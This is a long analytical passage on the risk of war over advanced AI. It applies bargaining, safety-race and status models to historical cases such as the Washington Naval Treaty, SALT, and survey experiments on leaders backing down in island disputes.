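China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. American experts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used highly enriched uranium from a source they could not identify. An attack planned around plutonium production might therefore have left the uranium source intact.

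The United States held back because most of its analysts had concluded that the shift in power would be small and that an attack might not prevent it, not because China had offered a guarantee. Similarly, the declining state in the two-year example stays at peace if its chance of winning falls only from 0.7 to 0.5, although it gets less than before.

Other governments have carried out such attacks. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. In each case the attacker was stronger than its target, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. After the 1981 attack, however, Iraq pursued uranium enrichment in secret, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. Bombing a visible programme can therefore lead to a hidden one, which is the situation Debs and Monteiro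 consider most dangerous.

These cases are a poor guide to a contest between two nuclear powers, and the attackers in them were ahead. But a state that is still strong and expects to fall behind has the same motive to attack.

### Preventing a lead by threatening sabotage

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's 1995 argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It claims that the risk of war is significant in the period before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. A state that expects its rival to gain overwhelming power has little reason to believe the rival's promises about how it will use that power.

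*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this fear into a source of stability through a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the Cold War nuclear standoff. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would expect this, so none would try.

Under the bargaining model, the proposal is attractive because the leading state doesn't have to promise to behave well after it wins. Its rivals would keep it from gaining the strength that makes such promises worthless. The proposal also needs no treaty. But sabotage is itself a form of escalation, so the proposal reduces the risk of one kind of conflict by making another more acceptable.

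Preventive sabotage requires rivals to know when a project has become dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. A government could act too late, or against a project that was never going to succeed. The Americans misjudged the German bomb project for years and would have had no reason to spare it if sabotage had been easy.

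Experts also disagree about whether sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues cite writers on several sides, including Wildeford and Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). If sabotage only delayed a project, rivals would have to repeat it, and each attempt could bring retaliation. A state that expected sabotage would also try to protect and conceal its work. If it succeeded, the threat of sabotage would be a weaker deterrent, and rivals would be less sure what the state was doing.

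Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would start a war over AI under present conditions. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. For the latter point, they cite Burdette and Demelash (2025), a RAND working paper on preventive attack.

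A government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. A race could also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

### What nuclear weapons change

Fearon is less worried about a war between great powers than people who apply his model to AI are. He contributed a chapter to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people can. According to the collection's editors, Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike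 or defend perfectly against them.

Fearon's reasons are mostly practical. Such an attack would be extremely complex, and nobody could test it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its systems off outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He is more concerned that AGI could help small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

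This argument fits his older model, though not in the obvious way. In the two-year example, a moderate rise in the cost of war doesn't prevent an attack. If war costs the declining state 0.3 instead of 0.2, it expects 1.1 from fighting and only 1.0 from peace. The higher cost makes war less attractive this year, but it also makes the state less willing to fight next year, when its rival can then leave it with nothing. Peace becomes the better choice only when the cost is above 0.4. The cost of nuclear retaliation is far above any such threshold, since it could exceed the value of the whole prize.

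A secure nuclear arsenal protects a state against conquest, so the state may lose the race, expect worse terms for decades and still prefer peace. It could still lose markets, allies or influence. Those losses would be serious and could lead to sabotage or smaller clashes that neither side expects to become nuclear.

Much depends on whether leaders believe their arsenals are safe. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that a government might attack because it feared a rival would soon be able to disarm it, even if this was technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues also think Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily, because something can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon's argument is strongest for AI that resembles present systems or is moderately better. Arrangements that help both sides keep their nuclear forces secure, and let them see that those forces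 are secure, would address the fear of being disarmed more directly than a general promise of good conduct.

### Racing at the expense of safety

A government that sees no good way to attack can still try to catch up. Miles Brundage warns in the RAND collection that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences may worsen as the technology improves. Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long period in which states don't know what their rivals can do, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. They disagree partly about whether knowing more about a rival makes a state more careful.

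Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a model that helps with this question. Two states compete to develop a powerful military technology. Each starts with some level of research capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that state 1 wins is:

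e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is low, luck matters a great deal, so a state that is behind may still win. When it is very high, the state that performs better almost always wins.

The winner then uses the technology. This succeeds with probability *s*, in which case the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *η*. Otherwise it causes a disaster and both states get 0. The variable *η* is enmity, or how much a state minds its rival's success. When *η* is at its maximum of 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

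Suppose two equally capable states are in a race with *m* = 4 and maximum enmity. If both choose full safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one state lowers its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 69% and its expected payoff rises to 0.55, even though it now faces a 20% risk of disaster if it wins. The other state has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until each reaches 0.5. Their chances of winning are then equal again, but the risk of disaster is 50% and each state's expected payoff is only 0.25.

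If two states are equally capable and know it, the model gives a safety level of 2/(*m*·*η*), or full safety if that number is above 1.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.2 | Risk of disaster if the loser gets nothing | Risk of disaster if the loser gets half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 69% | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 83% | 75% | 50% |

A more decisive race is more dangerous because each cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, for most values in their model, greater decisiveness either increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. The last column shows how much the loser's outcome matters. At *m* = 4, both states choose full safety if the loser can expect half of what the winner gets.

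The outcome also depends on how far apart the states are. Suppose again that *m* is 4 and the loser gets nothing, but one state is about 0.94 ahead in capability. The leader now chooses full safety and still wins three times out of four. The trailing state becomes more reckless, lowering its safety to one third from the 0.5 it would have chosen in an equal race. But the overall risk of disaster drops from 50% to about 17%, because the trailing state seldom wins.

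This is why revealing capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are nearly level may cut safety drastically to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public, and find that the public race is safer unless decisiveness is high.

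Their model leaves out two important possibilities, that capability changes during the race and that one state attacks the other. In its basic form, it also counts only the winner's safety, though a trailing laboratory can cause an accident too. When they let the loser affect safety, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the influence grows. The effect of a wide gap is also less certain than the example suggests. In a model they cite by Stafford and colleagues (2021), a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

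### Sharing information or sharing the prize

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of RAND, describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. The numbers above produce such a dilemma if *m* is 4, the loser gets nothing, and each state can choose only full safety or a safety level of 0.7. If both choose full safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one cuts safety, it expects 0.54 and its rival expects 0.23. If both cut safety, each expects 0.35.

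Knowing the rival's capability helps little here, because a state does better by cutting safety regardless. Even proof that the rival is being careful would not help by itself. The states would need to detect violations and punish them, though the punishment would only have to outweigh the gain from a violation, which is about 0.04.

The problem changes if the only alternative to full safety is a reckless sprint with a safety level of 0.5. A state that sprints against a careful rival then gets 0.44, which is less than the 0.5 it gets by also being careful. It prefers to sprint only if it expects the rival to sprint, so reliable information about the rival's conduct could be enough to keep both careful. What an agreement should reveal therefore depends on the kind of shortcut available, since information about safety practices can calm a race that information about capabilities would speed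 up.

Sharing the prize helps in both cases. In the earlier race, where the two states can choose any level of safety, they end up with a 50% risk of disaster. If they agree beforehand that the winner will give the loser a third of the prize, each state gains less by overtaking its rival, and both choose full safety. Each can then expect half the prize on average, twice as much as without the agreement.

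But the winner will have every reason to keep the whole prize once it has the technology. This is the same commitment problem as in the bargaining example, where the rising state could not be trusted to hand over 0.2 next year. If the trailing state expects the winner to break the agreement, it will act as though the loser gets nothing and cut safety from the start. Proposals for shared AI development would have to give both states control over something the winner needs, such as the computers that run the technology, before either knows who will win.

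## Why second place can itself count as a defeat

Even if the winner of a race shares the prize and the loser trusts it to go on sharing, the loser has still come second, and other governments know it. States race partly for rank, which the winner can't share.

### A good that nobody can divide

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. A state's status, meaning its rank as other states recognise it, is a positional good. Status also exists only in people's beliefs, so a state can't have high status in secret the way it can own a powerful weapon in secret. In the *Introduction* to *Fighting for Status*, Renshon (2017) defines status by what the members of a group believe about a state's place, including what they think the other members believe.

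If two rival states care only about which of them comes first, we can give first place a value of 1 and second place a value of 0. The values always add up to 1, so whatever one state gains, the other loses. The winner could give the loser money, markets or the technology itself, but the loser would be no better off because the order would stay the same.

Real governments want things besides first place, so the winner can sometimes compensate the loser. If coming second hurts the loser as much as losing trade worth 4, a transfer worth 4 should make up for it. But a public transfer can look like charity. If accepting it hurts the loser's standing by the equivalent of another 3, the winner has to transfer 7, and the larger gift may look even more like charity.

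Two states can also share first place. If sole first place is worth 1 and a tie is worth 0.5 to each state, a tie gains the challenger 0.5 and loses the former leader 0.5. Recognising a rival as an equal is therefore a concession, even if the leader gives up no money or weapons.

Governments can have practical reasons to care about their rank. Renshon argues that rank brings deference and freedom of action, so a state that loses it may do worse in later disputes.

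### Imitating, competing or changing the subject

A state with a poor rank still has choices. *Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) explains Chinese and Russian policy since the Cold War through social identity theory, which holds that groups want a distinctive and positive identity. According to a review from Air University Press, the paper draws three strategies from the theory. A state can imitate higher-ranked states to win their acceptance, as Catherine the Great did when she tried to westernise Russia. It can try to equal or overtake the leader. Or it can seek standing by presenting an apparent weakness as a strength or by excelling in another field.

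Excelling in another field is the most promising strategy for a shared arrangement, because both rivals can then come first in something. Suppose leading in spaceflight is worth 3 to state A and 1 to state B, while leading in medicine is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If A leads in both, A gets 4 and B gets nothing. If each leads in the field it values more, each gets 3, which raises the total from 4 to 6. But the total rises only because the two states care about different things, and rivals usually race because they care about the same thing.

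Other states also have to take the new field seriously. Freedman (2025), in *Can Status Competition Save the World?*, argues that the rules of status can change, and that states may come to compete for it in green energy. In Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*, a set of reviews of Renshon's book, Barry O'Neill discusses a less hopeful example, the nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile that Vladimir Putin unveiled in 2018. The United States has nothing like them, but they don't change the strategic situation, because neither country could stop the other's existing missiles. O'Neill thinks their main appeal was probably prestige. But leading in a field that no one else has entered may not impress many people, and seeking standing through such weapons is unlikely to reassure other states.

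Larson and Shevchenko conclude that the United States should offer status to rising powers as an incentive. International Security's *Prestige Matters*, a policy brief based on their article, says China and Russia contribute more to global governance when they expect doing so to raise their prestige. But it is hard to predict which strategy a state will choose, which Renshon counts among the theory's weaknesses. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) tries to explain why Russia has sought status more aggressively than China by looking at whether a state's power is rising or falling.

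### What the embassies show

Earlier studies of status and war compared the recognition a state received with the recognition its strength seemed to deserve. Some found that a gap between the two was associated with more conflict, some found less conflict, and some found no association.

Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, measures the gap more carefully. He starts with the diplomats each state receives and gives more weight to those from high-status senders, using the method Google developed to rank web pages. He then uses a second algorithm to sort states into communities based on their diplomatic ties, on the assumption that Mongolia, for example, does not compare itself with the United Kingdom. Within each community, he compares a state's rank in recognition with its rank in material capability. A state that ranks third for capability and eighth for recognition has a deficit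 of five places.

States with larger status deficits were significantly more likely to start wars and lesser militarised disputes, and deficits within a state's own community mattered most. Renshon's 2012 dissertation, also called *Fighting for Status*, describes the difference in how often states started disputes as overwhelming. It also finds that starting a conflict raises a state's status over the next five and ten years. According to Joslyn Barnhart's review, starting a conflict helps almost as much as starting and winning one. If so, a state that fights for status is harder to deter than a leader who gambles on a victory to stay in office, because the state can gain status without winning.

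The strength of the effect depends heavily on the states and years studied. It is stronger for small states than for major powers, whose local deficits seem to have no effect on whether they start disputes. Robert Trager, who also worked on the model of racing and safety described earlier, notes in his review that the effect is absent before the First World War. That is odd, because most historians think states cared more about status then than later. He also found that the data for 1817 strangely rank Bavaria first and England fifth. The results are therefore weak evidence about two great powers today.

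In *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression*, Barnhart studies a more severe kind of loss, using records of territorial change from 1816 to 2000. Great powers that had involuntarily lost territory in a humiliating way were more likely to try to seize land afterwards, particularly from states that had nothing to do with the loss. They rarely took direct revenge. Barnhart argues that a humiliated state cannot risk a second humiliation, so it picks a weaker target to show that it is still a great power.

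She later found the same tendency after lost wars. *The Consequences of Defeat* (2021) reports that recently defeated states start more disputes than other states, both with the victors and with countries that were not involved in the war. An arrangement between two rivals could therefore keep the peace between them while the loser restores its standing through a dispute with a neighbour. How badly a state lost may matter too, since *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026) argues that the severity of a defeat can suppress later conflict as well as redirect it. A state that loses a technology race loses no land or soldiers, so the effect is probably weaker than after a lost war.

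### Rank or safety

The main objection to all this research is that status is hard to separate from security. A state that loses territory also loses resources, and it may attack a weak neighbour to replace them. Renshon's measure has a similar problem, because a state's status deficit rises automatically if it grows stronger while its diplomatic ties stay the same. Trager points out that Renshon's results may therefore reflect changing power, which can cause war for the reasons in Fearon's bargaining model.

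Leaders' words often fit both explanations. On 24 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned his colleagues that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would have to take "second place among the Powers". Renshon reads this mainly as concern about status. Jack Levy and William Mulligan think Russian leaders feared losing influence in the Balkans and their reputation for resolve. The next day Sazonov told the tsar that Russia's sole aim was to prevent Austrian hegemony in the Balkans, because the balance of power was in danger.

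Renshon's best reply is experimental evidence from a game in which putting in more money never paid. Before the game, he prompted some players to think about threats to their status. Those people put in more, and so did political and military leaders who took part. Because he assigned the prompts at random, differences in security can't explain the result. A game with small sums is very different from a decision to go to war, but the result shows that a threat to status can distort judgement by itself.

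States can also lose a contest for prestige without fighting. Levy notes that Germany, unable to challenge Britain at sea, abandoned their naval race in 1911 and 1912, moved resources back to its army and enjoyed a brief détente with Britain. In effect, Germany returned to land warfare, where it was already strong, but its larger army alarmed France and Russia.

### Five, five and three

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 made a ranking of naval powers legally binding. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its government budget on its navy. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy were allowed 175,000 tons each.

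Japan had asked for 70% of the American total instead of 60%. The difference mattered militarily because Japanese naval planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's under the 70% ratio, too small to attack by that estimate, but 1.67 times as large under the 60% ratio, which was large enough.

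In return for accepting the lower figure, Japan got a freeze on new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. The United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain agreed not to strengthen Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, an American fleet would have found it hard to fight in Japanese waters, so the freeze may well have been worth more to Japan than the ships it gave up. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions during the talks and knew that Japan would settle for 60%.

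The chief Japanese delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, thought Japan had made a good bargain because it could not afford to outbuild the United States and would have fallen further behind in an unlimited race. His naval adviser, Katō Kanji (no relation), thought Japan was entitled to equality in principle and could accept no less than 70% in practice. Katō Kanji became a leader of what historians call the fleet faction, which opposed the treaty faction for the next decade.

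The two factions fought their decisive battle over the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which set limits on smaller warships.

| What the Japanese navy wanted | What the treaty gave it |
|---|---|
| 70% of the American total in cruisers, destroyers and submarines | 69.75% |
| 70% in heavy cruisers | 60%, but with American building delayed so that Japan would keep about 70% until 1936 |
| 78,000 tons of submarines | 52,700 tons, the same as Britain and the United States |

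Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted these terms over the objections of Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff. Katō's supporters argued that the government had violated the emperor's right of supreme command by overruling the naval staff, and the main opposition party made the same accusation. Hamaguchi won ratification in October. On 14 November 1930 a young ultranationalist shot him at Tokyo Station. The gunman accused him of violating the supreme command but reportedly could not explain what that meant. Hamaguchi died the following August.

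Inukai Tsuyoshi, who had led the opposition's attack on the treaty, became prime minister in December 1931. Young naval officers killed him five months later. From 1933 the navy forced out many of the officers who had supported the treaties. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a new conference in London after the other powers refused it equality.

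### Whether the ratio did the damage

Until 1934 the navy's demands came largely from its war plans. If it had cared only about rank, 70% would have been no better than 60%, because both meant second place, and equality in submarines would have pleased it. Instead, its officers complained that the submarine tonnage was too small for their strategy. However, no war plan depends on the difference between 69.75% and 70%. By 1934 the navy was asking for a common upper limit, a demand about equality in a way the earlier ones had not been.

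The timing is also evidence that the ratio was not the main cause. Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister in June 1922, four months after he signed the treaty, which would have been unlikely if the country had felt deeply humiliated. Japan stayed within the battleship limits until they expired at the end of 1936. *The Delusion of Peak China* treats Japan's acceptance of the limits as evidence that rising powers often cooperate.

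Other slights did as much as the naval ratio to convince Japanese nationalists that the West would never treat Japan as an equal. In 1919 the Paris peace conference refused to include a statement of racial equality in the League of Nations Covenant, and in 1924 the United States barred Japanese immigrants. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* uses the American refusal to recognise Japan as an equal to illustrate why states deny such claims. A government may be anxious about its own position, have other interests at stake, or fear that granting the claim would undermine ideas that support order at home. If American leaders had that last fear about racial equality, giving Japan a better naval ratio would not have removed it. The Depression then discredited Japan's moderate governments, and the officers who began the conquest of Manchuria in 1931 were from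 the army, not the navy.

The ratio most likely gave an existing faction its argument, which was unusually good because anyone could understand it and the government could not deny it. The Washington treaty also kept Japan at three-fifths however much it grew, whereas *The Delusion of Peak China* cites research suggesting that groups cooperate more in a hierarchy they can rise in. The faction's victory did not improve Japan's actual position. In 1941 Japanese naval planners expected their fleet's strength to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's that year to about 30% by 1944, which gave them a reason to fight soon.

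### Equality in Moscow

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) offered the Soviet Union what Japan had failed to get, recognition as an equal. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. A treaty on missile defence set identical limits for both sides, and the other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The two leaders also signed a statement of Basic Principles that based recognition of each other's security interests on equality.

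Soviet leaders valued this statement at least as much as the arms limits. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko had told a party congress in 1971 that nobody could now settle any important question without the Soviet Union or against it. Only the United States could confirm such a claim. In her review of Renshon's book, Barnhart makes a similar point about Germany before 1914, which sought recognition almost entirely from Britain and France because they already had the rank it wanted.

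American critics saw the same agreements as a loss. The freeze allowed the United States 1,054 land-based missile launchers and up to 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union about 1,618 and up to 950. The Soviet total was 46% higher. The freeze did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States led in both and had roughly twice as many warheads altogether. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to demand that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

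Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met this demand at Vladivostok in 1974 by agreeing on a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side. The critics objected that the Soviet Union would keep about 300 very large missiles and the United States would have none. This was partly a serious argument about security, but the critics also disliked the tie itself, because the United States had been ahead.

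The benefit to the Soviet Union lasted a few years at most. During the Middle East war of October 1973, the United States put its nuclear forces on alert to keep Soviet troops out, then ran the peace talks largely without Moscow. In January 1975 the Soviet government rejected a trade agreement because Congress had tied it to Jewish emigration. Soviet leaders thought equality entitled them to intervene in Africa as the United States did elsewhere, while many Americans thought the Basic Principles forbade it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on a second SALT treaty. However, both sides broadly observed the numerical limits into the 1980s.

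### What a text can change

Careful wording can avoid announcing a loser. Renshon argues that an event changes a state's standing only if it is public, dramatic and unambiguous. The Washington naval conference turned a vague impression that Japan was the third naval power into a figure that newspapers could print. A treaty that listed the ships each country could keep, with no ratio, would have been harder to turn into a slogan. But wording can't do much to hide who lost a race with a clear finish, such as the race to the Moon.

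States can easily grant each other equal ceremonial treatment when nothing else depends on it. At the Potsdam conference in 1945, Truman, Churchill and Stalin could not agree on who should enter the room first, so they entered at the same time through separate doors. Equal numbers of warships, however, can leave one side weaker where the fleets would meet. Suppose the United States has 100 ships and must keep 40 in other oceans. At a ratio of 5:3, Japan has 60 ships, the same number as the United States has in the Pacific. With equal totals, Japan has 100 ships there against 60. This is roughly why Britain and the United States refused a common limit in the 1930s, though Japan could reply that nothing stopped the Americans from sending their whole fleet to the Pacific.

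A common ceiling could still work if the weaker state cared more about having the right to build than about having the ships. It would accept an equal limit and then stay well below it. Its rival would need either to trust it to stay there or to have some warning of new construction. Such a bargain was more feasible for battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, than it would be for a technology that a state can expand quickly and in secret.

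Separate rankings avoid this problem because leading in medicine gives a state no advantage at sea. They work best if the losing state already values the other field and has a real chance of leading in it. If the winner proposes the field only after the race is over, it will look like a consolation prize.

None of these devices is likely to persuade specialists in the losing country. Japanese officers would have calculated the 60% ratio from any list of ships, and Jackson's staff could total the launchers themselves. In both countries the most damaging attacks on the agreements came from people who knew the figures well and had opposed concessions from the start.

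## How outside bodies help leaders back down

The Japanese and American governments had negotiated the terms their critics attacked, so they had to defend those terms as their own. A government that accepts a mediator's proposal or a court's ruling can put some of the responsibility on the mediator or court. How much this helps depends on how people at home treat a leader who backs down, and political scientists disagree about that.

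### The price of an empty threat

James Fearon set out the standard theory in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In it, two governments want the same thing, and neither knows how much the other will risk for it. Each can give way, fight, or escalate by making threats and moving troops in public. Every public step adds to a leader's audience costs, the political damage he would suffer at home for giving way. These costs also make threats more believable, since a bluffing leader has a reason to avoid a stand he expects to abandon.

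Audience costs can also trap a leader. Suppose giving up a disputed island would be a loss of 3 for him, fighting for it a loss of 6, and breaking a public promise to hold it a further loss of 4. He gives up the island if he has kept quiet. But if he has made the promise and his rival doesn't yield, giving up the island becomes a loss of 7, so he fights.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) argue in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that this seldom happens, because leaders prefer vague threats that leave them a way out and the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers for *Audience Costs* and found little evidence that the mechanism had decided any of them.

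Much of the evidence on the other side comes from survey experiments, in which researchers describe a crisis, randomly vary what the leader does and ask people whether they approve. Michael Tomz did this in 2007 and found that people thought worse of a president who made a threat and dropped it than of one who had stayed out from the start. But Trager (2011) points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare how much approval a president would lose by backing down with how much he would lose by going to war. If war would lose him more, even a president who cared only about polls would back down, and his rival should not believe the threat.

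Respondents may also punish a president who threatens to intervene and then doesn't because they think he missed a good opportunity, rather than because he broke his promise. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post by researchers on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes a test in which people learned whether Pentagon advisers expected the intervention to succeed. When the advisers expected success, people were also harder on a president who had stayed out all along, so the extra penalty for backing down shrank.

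The public still seems to value consistency. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested the reverse case, a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. That president also lost support, though less than one who abandoned a threat.

This disagreement matters because how much an outside body can do depends on what voters dislike about backing down. If they dislike the broken promise, their leader needs a good reason for changing course, which a mediator may be able to supply, but if they dislike the result, the leader needs a better result.

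### How political cover works

Suppose a president has sworn never to give up an island, and his rival has sworn to take it. An international court rules that the rival owns it. The president says he still thinks his country was right, but that it keeps its word and respects the law. His voters then decide whether he obeyed the court or lost his nerve. If enough of them believe he obeyed the court, his audience cost might fall from 4 to 2. His total loss from giving up the island would then be 5 instead of 7, and he would no longer fight.

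Voters might accept this for several reasons. The ruling shows them that an outsider without an obvious stake thought the terms fair, so their president probably did not give away more than he had to. Conceding to a court is also less humiliating than conceding to an enemy. Some voters may think the court has a right to decide. *To war or not to war* (Nguyen Cao, 2025) cites work by Erik Voeten suggesting that people may also extend the trust they have in their own courts to international ones.

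Cover has a drawback for a leader who still hopes to win. If his rival knows that a court or mediator would let him back down with little political damage, the leader's threats become less believable, because audience costs were what made them believable. He therefore has a reason to wait until he has decided to concede before seeking cover, which may be too late if a court takes years to reach a judgment.

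### Excuses for a Chinese leader

In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) describe a survey experiment they ran with Chinese respondents in 2015. Respondents read about a hypothetical clash with Japan over the islands that China calls the Diaoyu and Japan calls the Senkaku, in which China's leader made concessions. The experiment compared approval of a leader who gave no reason for backing down with approval of leaders who offered various justifications.

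Accepting mediation by the United Nations raised approval of the leader. Three justifications that needed no outside body also raised it: pledging to use economic sanctions instead of force, saying that the Chinese are a peaceful people, and pointing to the harm a conflict would do to China's development. Approval fell below the baseline only when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats. Nationalists and hawks reacted most strongly to that.

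Respondents evidently cared about whom the leader yielded to, since the islands were the same whether he yielded to the UN or to the United States. For the leader who has promised to hold his island, an American threat might raise the loss from fighting from 6 to 8. That is more than the 7 he would lose by conceding, so the threat should work. But if the threat also raises his audience cost from 4 to 6 by making conceding more shameful, he would lose 9 by conceding, so he fights anyway. Quek and Johnston draw a similar conclusion about American pressure, on the condition that public opinion constrains Chinese leaders at all.

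More recent polling fits this pattern. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,506 mainland adults, which found that people wanted the United States to treat Beijing as an equal in trade. The survey described them as "ready to deal but not back down". People may also accept a concession if they get something for it. China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) reports that a plurality supported negotiating over hypothetical proposals for China to back down on claims in the South China Sea in exchange for the Philippines reducing its military cooperation with the United States.

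The appeal to peace has limits. According to Good Authority's *Nationalism in China is running high. Here’s how Beijing reins it in*, people with antiwar feelings may still support force over territory, including Taiwan. Another set of experiments in China, *Managing Nationalism* (Chan and Quek, 2024), found that government persuasion could make citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival even when their feelings about the rival didn't change. Persuasion worked less well on the most patriotic citizens, who are the people a retreating leader most needs to calm.

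### Japan before and after losing an island

Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024), in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, ran a "mirror experiment" in Japan on the same dispute. They tested how backing down affected a leader's support and reputation, and whether the way he did it affected the rival leader. The justifications that protected a leader's support at home also limited the damage to his reputation among his own public, but they generally didn't limit the damage abroad. An outside body may therefore protect a leader's support at home while his rival still expects him to back down next time.

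In that study, China had flown drones over the disputed territory but had not taken any of it. Nguyen Cao studied what happens after territory is taken. In December 2021 he surveyed 1,905 Japanese voters, who read that China had occupied part of the Senkaku Islands and that their government had first taken a tough stance and then backed down. He randomly assigned them to six groups. One group got no explanation for backing down, and each of the others got one reason. They then rated the government on a five-point scale from strong disapproval (−2) to strong approval (2).

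| Reason the government gave | Share who approved | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | −0.52 |
| China threatened economic sanctions | about 22% | −0.45 |
| It was asking the UN to mediate | 35% | −0.14 |
| China threatened war | about 36% | −0.17 |
| Retaking the island would cost many lives | about 38% | −0.07 |
| It was suing China in an international court | about 42% | 0.08 |

Every reason except the threat of sanctions made a statistically significant difference, but none won the approval of even half the respondents. The scale had a neutral midpoint, so this does not mean that most people disapproved. Nguyen Cao describes the lawsuit and UN mediation as the most effective responses, but in his figures, citing casualties did slightly better than UN mediation, so a Japanese prime minister could have done about as well by telling people how many soldiers would die.

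The lawsuit did best, but it is a poor test of political cover. The government was announcing a case, not obeying a judgment, and respondents may have seen the lawsuit as another way to get the island back. Nguyen Cao thinks the result reflects a strong belief among the Japanese that their legal claim is better. The UN group heard that the government wanted mediation, but not what the mediator would propose. Neither group had to judge the hardest part of the process, in which the outside body sides with China and the government complies.

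Trager's objection to Tomz applies here too. Nguyen Cao left out a version in which Japan sent troops, partly because it would have involved the United States, so his results don't show whether the public would have preferred a war.

Losing the island affected approval more than any of the excuses did. About 45% of respondents in the drone study approved of backing down without a reason, compared with 21% in this one. With UN mediation, the figures were roughly 60% and 35%. Mediation therefore raised approval by about 15 points in both studies, but produced a majority only in the drone study. The two surveys differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an outside body is more useful before a loss than after it.

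In a working paper, Nguyen Cao has since reported a similar experiment in Taiwan about Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese-held islands near the Chinese coast. Respondents opposed using force to retaliate, whether or not China gave assurances that its aims were limited. But they were also dissatisfied if their government did not retaliate, whatever excuse it gave. A government in that position has no popular option, and a mediator can't provide one.

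Whether an excuse works also depends on the kind of promise a leader breaks. *Reneging on Alliances* (Quek, Souva and Xu, 2023) found that excuses that soften the reaction when a leader abandons a threat don't soften it when a leader abandons an ally. The high cost of keeping the promise did reduce the backlash.

### How public anger looks from abroad

A government that expects to need an outside body's help to back down should probably avoid stirring up public anger at home first. But that anger can also be useful in a crisis if it persuades the other side that the government can't retreat.

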